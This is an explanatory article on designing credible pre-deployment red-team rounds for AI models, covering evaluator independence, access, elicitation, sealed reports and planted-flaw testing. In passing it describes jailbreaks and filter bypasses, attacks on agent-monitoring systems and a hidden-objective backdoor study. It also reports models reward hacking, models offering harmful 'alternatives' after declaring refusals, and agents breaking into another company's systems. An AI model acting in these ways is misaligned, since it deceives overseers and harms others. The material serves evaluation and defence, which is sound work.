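# Internal pre-deployment red teaming of AI models with at least three independent evaluators

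## What a pre-deployment red-team round is

In AI development, red teaming is a structured, adversarial search for flaws in a system, such as harmful outputs, unintended behaviour and ways to misuse it. A developer about to release a model can organise this search as a round. Each round covers one named version of the model, has a start and an end, and produces a report.

In a small round, engineers might set aside a checkpoint (a version of the model saved at one point in its training) and give three evaluators access to it: a security engineer from another department, a biologist on a short contract and a four-person testing firm. All three get the same brief, which lists the harms that worry the company. They have no shared chat channel and do not see each other's notes. Within two weeks, each sends in a report. The engineer has found a wording that gets the model to write working attack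 code. The testing firm has found the same weakness by a different method, along with a smaller one. The biologist reports nothing serious. A release committee reads the reports and decides whether to release the model, send it back for repairs and another test, or hold it.

The rule behind this example is short: internal pre-deployment red teaming with at least three independent evaluators.

### Red teaming and the tests around it

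People in the field use "red teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, offers usable distinctions in its *Comment Regarding "NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11"*, sent to the US standards institute NIST. The comment uses "evaluation" for any systematic measurement of an AI system's properties, which includes both red teaming and benchmarking. A red team tries to show that a capability exists, without claiming how often it would appear in ordinary use. A benchmark estimates how likely a behaviour is across a certain range of inputs.

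Benchmark tests, capability evaluations and red teaming use different methods to check for the same risk, such as a model helping someone break into a company's network. In a benchmark test, the developer gives every version of the model the same thousand requests for such help and counts the refusals. In a capability evaluation, testers place the model in a practice network with a known weakness and record whether it gets in. A red teamer works without a fixed list, trying role play, splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces and switching languages until something works or time runs out.

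An audit examines the organisation as well as the model. The auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests its own policy promised and who signed off on the results. Apollo Research counts evaluations as one part of auditing, alongside checks on governance and compliance. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. For example, a customer who gets the released model to produce attack code can submit the transcript for payment.

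These activities inform one another. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning red-team data into automated evaluations that the company can repeat on later models. Still, it matters which activity a company thinks it is doing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from older security literature that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. That seems plausible, since staff who expect to be graded have a reason to withhold information.

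### How the practice reached AI companies

By the 1960s, according to Feffer and colleagues, the US armed forces were using "red team" for people who modelled Soviet behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice of playing the adversary to find where a system is vulnerable to attack. AI developers then broadened the term. Network intruders want something the owner has locked away, but a chatbot can also harm a user who has no bad intentions, so AI red teams look for biased answers and malfunctions as well.

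OpenAI's external testing of DALL-E 2, its image generator, is an early and well-documented case. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws before release. One of their main suggestions was to give the first version only to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and about 400 people had access when Vox's article came out. The testers also got past the filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", prompts for something that merely looks like the forbidden subject. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company strengthened its defences against this before deploying the system.

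OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022. It took on 41, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with partly finished safeguards. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI called the exercise very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

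In July 2023 several AI companies made the practice a public commitment. The first item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a list of voluntary commitments, is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies promised a testing regime that would draw on independent domain experts and cover all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. A separate item commits them to bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, because weaknesses may remain even after robust red teaming.

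Three months later, the US government defined AI red teaming in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers, and dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do most of it.

Security specialists at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* that the definition covers much more than security and does not strictly require anyone to attack anything. Feffer and colleagues found it "strikingly vague". It does not specify which risks a red team should catch, who should take part besides the developers, or what should happen to the findings. They also warned that presenting red teaming as the solution to every AI risk verges on "security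 theater". They are right about the definition, which two of the model's own engineers could satisfy in an afternoon.

The order also told the Commerce Department to have guidelines for red-team tests drawn up, and to make companies that develop the most powerful models report their red-team results to the government. As worded, the reporting requirement covered the results of testing and set no minimum number of evaluators. None of this is in force, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His own *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to certain frontier models. It rules out any reading that would create mandatory preclearance, and it does not use the term "red teaming". Writers on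 the subject still quote the 2023 definition and argue with it.

### Internal, pre-deployment, independent, at least three

A red-team round is internal if the developer runs it, which means the developer picks the checkpoint, writes the brief and receives the reports. The evaluators can be staff or invited outsiders. Under the rule, a company that invites an outside biologist into its own round is still running an internal round, with one external evaluator. Ahmad and colleagues use the term differently. They define an internal red team as a company's own dedicated testers and count any testing by outsiders as external red teaming. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, was internal in both senses, or very nearly so. More than 20 of its own experts first probed the bare model, with some help from national security specialists, and more than 50 later tested the application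 with safeguards built in. OpenAI's exercise on GPT-4 was internal only in the sense that OpenAI ran it.

Most models are deployed in stages, so "pre-deployment" can mean before any one of them. Staff may use a new model for their own work weeks before any customer sees it. A few trusted partners may come next, and the public last. The voluntary commitments of 2023 concern public releases. The 2026 order provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. Neither cut-off protects the developer itself. A model that can run code on the developer's machines can do damage there long before launch, so a developer that takes this risk seriously has to hold a round before the first internal use. The safeguards are often unfinished by then, so part of what the evaluators find will be out of date by release, and a second round may be needed.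 Microsoft ran two rounds while developing Bing Chat, for the related reason that many risks depend on the application and do not show in the bare model.

Evaluators can be independent of the developer, meaning free of the control, pay and interests of those who want the model released. They can also be independent of one another, meaning that they work without seeing each other's results and tend not to miss the same problems. Apollo Research uses only the first sense when it defines independent red teaming as work by people who are neither employees of the company nor otherwise beholden to it. By that standard, a round with staff evaluators can never be independent. A weaker standard requires only that evaluators be separate from the team that built the model, which staff can be. A company that advertises "independent" testing should say which standard it means.

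Evaluators can be independent of the developer without being independent of each other. Three outside consultants with no obligations to the developer may still all miss the same problems if they share a document and divide the work.

The difficulty with "at least three" is deciding whether to count people, teams or organisations. The 50-odd Microsoft experts worked together in weekly sprints from an established list of risks, so under the rule they seem more like one large evaluator than fifty. An evaluator that uses a program to generate attacks also counts only once. Google DeepMind, for example, used one language model to generate hundreds of thousands of test questions for another, its Gopher chatbot, and a scoring model to pick out the harmful replies.

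The count also depends on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum lists thirteen main fields for the 41 people who tested GPT-4, an average of about three per field. In the invented round at the start, only one of the three evaluators, the biologist, was equipped to judge biological risks, so the finding of "nothing serious" on biology rested on one person's word. A developer can have three evaluators in total but fewer than three who can assess the most important threat. Neither the 2023 definition nor the voluntary commitments set a number, so the choice of three needs its own justification.

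### Builders, evaluators and deciders

A round involves three roles inside the developer. Builders train the model and its safeguards, and fix the problems evaluators find. Evaluators look for failures and report them. Deciders read the reports and decide whether to release the model. In a small company one person may do two of these jobs, and someone who wants the model released may be tempted to go easy on it. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that some researchers there were eager to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up.

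Builders and evaluators still have to cooperate, because a round needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm with the system and by what means. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a company's internal teams generally make the first choices about what to test, because they know the early results and expect certain new abilities. Outside experts then refine or extend the list. Similarly, in 2023 Anthropic and biosecurity experts first defined the threats, the barriers that stop a would-be attacker and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability. The experts then probed the model for more than 150 hours in all. Apollo Research would limit this cooperation by keeping the evaluators' methods from the builders, who might otherwise, even unintentionally, tune the model to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk.

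What evaluators can find also depends on the access the company gives them. The model is the trained program itself, while the system also includes everything around it, such as filters, tools and the user interface. Safeguards, which many documents call mitigations, may be in the model, as when it is trained to refuse, or in the system, as with a filter that blocks an answer. Evaluators may type into the product as a customer would, or they may use an API, a connection through which their own software can send requests in bulk. Either way, they usually see only the inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access. Deeper access includes the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers set during training.

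Ahmad and colleagues sort the versions of a model that red teamers may receive by how complete the safeguards are. An early snapshot may have none, a later version may refuse some requests but lack the outer filters, and a still later version may have both. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including monitoring to detect abuse and enforcement to act on it, and testing at that stage is no longer pre-deployment.

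## What makes a round credible

When three evaluators report nothing serious, the release committee has to work out why. The model may be safe, or the evaluators may have searched for the wrong harm, tested an old checkpoint, run out of time, or been blocked for two weeks by a filter that a customer will get past in an afternoon. A round is credible when its design lets even a reader who does not trust the company rule out the explanations other than safety.

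Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for assessing a round, sorted by phase. Before the round, the organisers should be able to say which version of the model they will test, which safeguards it already has, which threat model they will probe and why, and how they will judge success. During the round, they should be able to say who is on the team, what its likely blind spots are, how much time and computing power it gets, and whether a real attacker would have similar resources. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, what the round cost, who is in charge of the repairs, and how the repairs will be checked.

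The same paper examines six published exercises, including the ones on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Gopher. All six uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but the public accounts give little detail. Only three included examples of the harmful behaviour, one of them with a full data set of 38,961 attacks, and none gave the complete financial cost. The developers often described their fixes so briefly that Feffer and colleagues could not tell whether they had dealt with the risk. The companies may have done more in private, but an outside reader cannot take that into account.

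### Threat model and checkpoint

The threat model comes first because it defines what "nothing serious" means. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the model's abilities that would help. Their example is a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science degrees. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so a suitable test checks whether the model can troubleshoot experiments as well as someone with a doctorate.

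Companies weaken a round when they give evaluators a brief as broad as "find harmful outputs". Feffer and colleagues found that some evaluators with little time kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. But a narrow brief steers evaluators away from risks nobody anticipated. One compromise is to assign most of the hours to named threats, leave the rest open, and list the untested risks in the report.

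The choice of checkpoint can also raise doubt about whether the company released the model that the evaluators tested. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, received two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ran its knowledge benchmarks on the later one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one of several checkpoints, which SecureBio describes as "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Evaluators in this position rely on the developer's statement that the checkpoint represents the model it plans to release.

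A developer can reduce that dependence by giving evaluators a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. An auditor can later compare it with the hash of the released model. Developers usually undermine this check by continuing to train the model after the evaluators have reported. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests. Few companies say this, though any company that released the version it tested could easily do so.

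### Access

A credible round tests the model both with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. For one task, SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design DNA sequences that would get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright. A second variant, with no filters and no training to refuse, scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. It reliably found a known way around a commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

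Tests with the safeguards off don't show how the deployed model will behave. OpenAI's biological filters were off when SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave in deployment. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. A model can be tested more intensively and still refuse fewer high-risk prompts than the best models, which is a good reason to ask for test results as well as the amount of testing.

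Some flaws are hard to find from the model's answers alone. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a framework paper that draws on earlier research, black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits, and developers decide who gets access and in what form. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more access than most companies give. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's definition of adequate access includes the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The institute also gathered information on the access companies gave outside evaluators, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

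Embedded evaluators can get deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases involving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case was a pre-deployment round, but they show how deep evaluators' access has been so far and how long it has lasted.

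| Test | Deepest access | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), outside evaluators | API to a version without refusal training or filters | Over two weeks, at most three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), outside evaluators | API with safety filters off | Over three weeks, at most five |
| Grok 4 (xAI), outside evaluators | API to a version without refusal training or filters | Over five weeks |
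| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), outside evaluators | API to a version without refusal training or filters | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), SecureBio | API with biological filters off | 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| Agent monitoring at Anthropic, METR | On site, part of the monitoring systems | Three weeks |
| Incident at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | On site, no queries to the model involved | Six days |

The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the four companies at the top of the table reported giving outsiders access to the model's internals. Investigators working on site can also lack good access. At OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

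A round's credibility also depends on when testing ends. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 ended after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. If the threat model includes damage inside the company, that was too late to prevent it. xAI reported finishing its tests before wide internal deployment.

### Time, budget and elicitation

The length of a round is a poor measure of the effort put into it. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days. Three of its experts, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent a total of only about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints, or roughly seven hours each. Automated benchmarks filled much of the rest of the time. SecureBio acknowledges that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could break the safeguards. The exercises in Feffer and colleagues' sample varied widely in length.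 Developers red-teamed two of the models for six to seven months before release, while crowdsourced evaluators spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

To judge a round, a reader needs to know the hours spent per evaluator and per threat, the number of attempts, and the computing budget. Companies can weaken the testing without shortening the round, for example by capping the number of requests. Google DeepMind set limits for its outside evaluators, though higher ones than customers get.

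Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance the model is capable of. Doing it well reduces the suspicion that the model failed because the tester was clumsy. Much depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the British government's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. A score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI is right to ask evaluators to label it as one.

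Elicitation also applies to attacks on safeguards. In the same institute's tests of GPT-5.5, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then had a coding program build a harness that reused the pattern automatically across turns. If a red team only types prompts by hand, its report should limit its claims to resistance against manual prompting.

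A raw count of successes or refusals can overstate or understate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. On review, some successes turned out to be reward hacking, in which the model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Excluding them lowered the estimate to about six hours. On one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, a search of the transcripts for refusals would have scored GPT-5.5 as perfectly safe, because the model declared a refusal in every run. But it often then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request.

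Few rounds can include thorough elicitation for every threat. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, recommends starting with what is relevant to a decision, according to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI. For a release committee, this means spending the most hours on threats that could stop the release.

### Criteria and severity, fixed beforehand

Fixing the criteria before the test makes a round more credible, because people who already know the result tend to find reasons why it is acceptable. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. In their example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory quiz counts as strong evidence against expert-level ability, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A higher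 score is only weak evidence that the ability exists, and it leads to more tests.

A red-team round usually has no single score, so its criteria have to describe events. For example, the company might commit to holding the release if any evaluator gets a working attack within 20 hours and a second person can reproduce it. The severity scale also needs a written example for each level. Defining "critical" as "gives a person without programming experience a working way into a company network" lets the evaluators and the builders check whether a finding qualifies, whereas they will argue over every finding if the definition is "could cause serious harm".

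Evaluators who learn halfway through a round that a criterion makes no sense should be able to change it, as long as the change is visible. A dated first version and a dated revision are enough to show it. Making such changes visible is one purpose of pre-registration in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, an evaluation protocol that puts most weight on the planning stages.

A round's credibility also depends on who applies the severity scale. Google DeepMind let its outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their own methods, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company's internal experts, who had an interest in the release, then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity under existing frameworks and wrote the reports. A round is more credible when each evaluator rates their own findings first and the company records any different rating beside the original.

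### Logs, sealed reports and joint review

Each evaluator should keep a separate log of every attempt, including failed ones, with the time, checkpoint, settings, prompt and response. A reader needs the failed attempts to tell whether an evaluator tried 20 approaches or 2,000, and nobody can reproduce a finding without knowing the settings.

Privacy protections make these logs more important. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor retain what outside evaluators type, and OpenAI offers similar terms on request where technically feasible. This keeps builders from studying the tests and training against them. It also means the evaluator's log may be the only record of the round. The common failure is to paste the best transcripts into a slide deck and lose the rest.

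Each evaluator submits a sealed report before seeing anyone else's. If two evaluators report the same weakness, the committee will take it more seriously, but only if neither learned of it from the other. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard in much the same way. The three lead authors each built on the same earlier checklist alone, then compared and combined their drafts.

Companies usually let evaluators learn of each other's findings before the deadline by accident. For example, someone sets up a shared channel for technical problems, an evaluator asks there whether anyone else has noticed the model's odd behaviour in Portuguese, and by evening all three are testing in Portuguese. Keeping findings separate means that evaluators will duplicate some work. It also requires an exception for urgent dangers, which an evaluator should report to the developer at once but to the other evaluators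 only after the deadline.

In the joint review, the evaluators open the reports together and try to reproduce one another's findings. This removes flukes, misreadings and differences in how people rate severity. The evaluators may feel pressure to agree, especially if the head of the product chairs the meeting, and a review held the evening before launch is unlikely to change anything. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements over what the results mean and how long they allowed for interpreting them before deployment.

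### Retest

After the review, the builders fix what they can, and someone has to test the fixes on the new checkpoint. The easiest way to cheat on this test, deliberately or not, is to reuse only the prompts from the report. For example, if an evaluator got attack code by asking for a scene in a play, the builders can train the model to refuse scenes in plays, but the same request framed as a school exercise may still work.

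SecureBio protects its benchmarks against a similar problem. It keeps some tasks private and compares the model's results on them with its results on the rest. It also gives developers only summary statistics, so they cannot identify particular tasks and train for them. A red team has to share more than this, because builders need transcripts to understand a flaw, but it can hold back some of the evidence. An evaluator with eight working prompts might hand over five, keep three for the retest, and then write some new ones.

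The repaired model should also be tested on a sample of ordinary requests, since a crude repair may make it refuse harmless ones. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, it used both harmful and safe prompts and found that the model correctly answered 99% of the safe ones.

### Publication

A public report lets outsiders check everything above and see whether the company selected only the flattering parts. For GPT-5, OpenAI had the final say over what its system card included from the evaluators' reports. Evaluators could publish on their own, but confidentiality agreements required them to get OpenAI's approval for anything about the pre-release period. METR published its full report.

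The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard for such work called AEF-1. Its key requirements include obtaining sufficient access and resources, minimising conflicts of interest, keeping control over the analysis, describing methods and results openly, and protecting sensitive information. How strict these are in practice depends on the evaluator. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, describes how it meets these requirements. It requests a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states publicly if its access was insufficient. It refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from the public report, but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio indicates whether any removal materially affects the conclusions.

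STREAM is a standard for the report itself, whoever writes it, with 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison with human performance, and interpretation. A reader can give a report one point, half a point or none on each criterion. Several criteria apply directly to a red-team round, such as naming the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard is designed for benchmarks and is not sufficient for red teaming. It also rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

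Full openness would be dangerous in some fields, because a good description of an attack also tells readers how to carry it out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should state why they built a test, which risks it covers and in which contexts the results apply. They can disclose all of this while withholding the hazardous details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This works better than asking readers to trust redactions, but it requires a third party with the time and expertise to review the details.

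### Testing the round with planted flaws

Evaluators may be poor at finding flaws even when all of these steps are in place. A company can measure how well they do by planting flaws for them to find. Software testers have long done this with bugs and call it "error seeding".

Someone who is neither a builder nor an evaluator makes copies of the checkpoint and adds flaws to them. They might train a copy to write attack code whenever a request mentions a certain job title, or disable a filter for one language. The flaws should range from easy to hard to find and cover the main threats. The person who added them keeps the list of flaws locked away. The evaluators know that some copies may contain planted flaws, but not which copies. They also test an unaltered copy, which shows how often they raise false alarms. The company deletes the altered copies afterwards.

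If the evaluators find *s* of *S* planted flaws, their detection rate is *s*/*S*. If they also find *n* real flaws, a simple estimate of the total number of real flaws is *n* × *S*/*s*. For example, evaluators who find 7 of 10 planted flaws and 14 real ones have probably missed about six real flaws, because 14 × 10/7 = 20. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to 40. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Real flaws are probably harder to find, since a person had to think of each planted flaw, and other people can think of it too.

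In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was toward chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim or how the researchers had instilled it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

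This is good evidence that access can decide the outcome of a round, although four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. The teams also differed in their members as well as their access. More importantly, the researchers had trained the aim into the model partly with invented documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, so anyone who searched the training data could find a written explanation of the aim, which seldom exists for flaws that arise by accident.

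Companies can test their monitoring on the same principle, by staging bad behaviour and checking whether anyone raises the alarm. In a similar exercise at Anthropic in 2026, METR's evaluator attacked the monitoring systems directly and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. A company that relies on monitoring to make up for what a red team misses should want to know before release how well that monitoring works.

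### Two rounds at the same price

Alder and Birch are invented companies, each about to release a coding assistant. Each worries that criminals will use its assistant to break into company networks. Each pays three evaluators for 100 hours apiece, at the same rate and with the same computing budget. The steps above are enough to judge which round deserves more trust.

Alder asks its evaluators to "find anything harmful". They test a five-week-old checkpoint through the customer interface, with every filter on. They build on one another's ideas in a shared document and hold a daily call to keep up morale. They produce 61 findings, most of them offensive jokes or variants of one role-play trick. Alder's product lead then writes a severity scale and rates the findings, none as critical. The builders block the prompts in the shared document, run them again and see only refusals. The company announces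 that experts spent 300 hours testing the model and found no critical issues.

Birch's brief describes one attacker, a criminal with basic programming skills and $5,000 who wants to get into the network of a small firm. Its evaluators get the launch candidate with all safeguards and a second version with none. Beforehand, Birch commits to holding the release if anyone gets a working attack out of the safeguarded version in under 20 hours. The evaluators work alone, keep logs and submit sealed reports. They find four of the five flaws that Birch planted in a third copy, plus nine real ones. One of the nine is a working attack that took 11 hours. Birch holds the release for three weeks while the builders repair the model. The evaluators retest it with prompts they had kept back, and one still works, so the builders have to try again. The public report describes all this in six pages, with the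 attack removed.

Alder's round is less credible, even though its announcement sounds better, with more findings, none of them critical, and no delay. The evaluators never saw the model without its filters, and nobody knows how the current checkpoint behaves. The 61 findings may reflect one evaluator's idea that the other two copied. The company chose its definition of "critical" after reading the results, and its retest showed only that the model had learned to refuse the prompts in the document.

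Birch's round has gaps as well. The evaluators spent nearly all their time on a single attacker, so a skilled team with more money might do far better. Five planted flaws are too few to give a useful detection rate. Nobody tested for biological misuse, as page two of Birch's report states.

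## Internal and external evaluators, and independence from the developer

Birch, the more careful of the two invented companies, was paying the evaluator whose attack delayed its launch by three weeks. A less patient company might leave that evaluator out of the next round. Evaluators who expect this have a reason to test a model leniently, whether they are employees or contractors. A reader therefore needs to know who controls what an evaluator depends on, as well as whether the evaluator is internal or external.

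### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence from the developer depends on seven things that a reader can check separately: who the evaluator reports to, who pays them, who chooses them, who controls the scope of their work, what information they can access, whether they have the right to publish, and whether they are protected from retaliation. Developers often allow independence in only some of these respects.

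An evaluator reports to whoever sets their tasks and judges their work. The organisation chart shows who this is for staff, and for a contractor it is the manager who approves the invoices. If that person is also responsible for the launch date, every serious finding creates a problem for the evaluator's own boss.

Pay includes salary, shares, fees and gifts in kind. An employee with shares gains from a successful launch even if the salary is fixed. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, removes a contractor's most direct incentive to report favourably, but the contractor may still hope for more work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Knowing what share of an evaluator's income comes from the developer helps in judging the evaluator's independence.

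A developer that picks the evaluators can choose lenient ones, or ones without the skill to find much. It can reasonably reject people who fail a security check, but the arrangement should also specify whether it can reject anyone else and whether it must give a reason. The developer could also let a committee of its board choose the evaluators, or trustees with no stake in sales.

Scope means the harms and model versions that an evaluator may examine and the methods they may use. A broad scope is of little use without access, because a developer can let evaluators investigate anything and still refuse them the records they need. The best evidence of both scope and access is a list of the requests the developer refused, which evaluators should be free to publish.

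An external evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not all the evidence for them. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to review how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially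 sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Both accounts can be true. METR could reach and publish an uncomfortable conclusion, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. The review was not a red-team round, but the same would apply to a red team working under the same terms.

A developer can retaliate against an employee by firing them or stalling their career, and against an outside evaluator by ending their contract or access. It can also retaliate against employees who help an evaluator. A promise not to retaliate is hard to verify beforehand, so the best evidence is how the developer treated the last person who reported bad news.

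### Four hard cases

The table compares four types of evaluator on these parts: a staff red team that reports to the head of the product, a paid contractor under a confidentiality agreement, a government institute, and a non-profit that takes no money from the developer but needs its permission to test. The entries describe typical arrangements, but a particular contract or law can change them.

| | Staff under the product head | Paid contractor | Government institute | Unpaid non-profit |
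|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To the person who wants the launch | To its own management, with a client to satisfy | To a ministry or agency | To its own board |
| Pay | Salary, often shares | Fee from the developer | Public money | Donations, perhaps free use of models |
| Choice of evaluators | Product head | Developer | Institute picks its staff | Non-profit picks its staff, developer decides whether to invite it |
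| Scope | Product head decides | Contract decides | Negotiated | Negotiated |
| Access | Usually the deepest | What the contract grants | What the developer offers, unless a law requires more | What the developer offers |
| Right to publish | None | With permission | Its own, within secrecy rules and agreements | Depends on the access agreement |
| Likely retaliation | Dismissal, poor reviews | No further work | Less access, political pressure | Less access |

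The staff team does badly on every criterion except access. Moving it out from under the product head would fix the reporting line at almost no cost, but the company would still pay its members' salaries and give them shares.

The contractor may look better in an announcement than the contract's terms justify. A company can truthfully say that external experts tested its model and, if the contract forbids them to speak, set aside their findings. A narrower confidentiality agreement would protect the company's legitimate secrets just as well by covering attack details and trade secrets, while leaving the contractor free to state its conclusions.

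A government institute relies on the developer for access to the model, even though it does not need the developer's money. Early access under the 2026 American order is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one report can offer less next time. The developer may also influence the scope of the testing. When Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, it tested harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied. Governments can also have their own reasons to want a release. CNBC reports that President Trump is unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market.

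METR is the best-known example of an unpaid non-profit evaluator. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Donors could pay for the tokens. CNBC reported that in August 2026 METR announced it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But donors can't buy METR access to an unreleased model, so a developer could punish METR by no longer inviting it to evaluate.

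### What insiders and outsiders do well

Internal evaluators know how the model was trained, which early tests went badly and which safeguards were rushed. They can start on the day a checkpoint is ready, while an external evaluator may spend that week on a contract, a security check and login problems. The company can also give staff its most sensitive versions without sending anything outside.

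Outside evaluators bring expertise that few developers can afford to keep in-house. A company may need a virologist for only two weeks a year. Outsiders are sometimes also better placed to test in classified fields, where developers may lack the data they need, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its report on third-party assessments. People who did not build the model also have not absorbed the builders' assumptions about how it can fail.

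The public has more reason to believe external evaluators than internal ones, because every company would like to call its own model safe. But external evaluators are not necessarily competent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that external methods vary in quality, and that few people have both deep knowledge of a dangerous field and skill at drawing out what a model can do.

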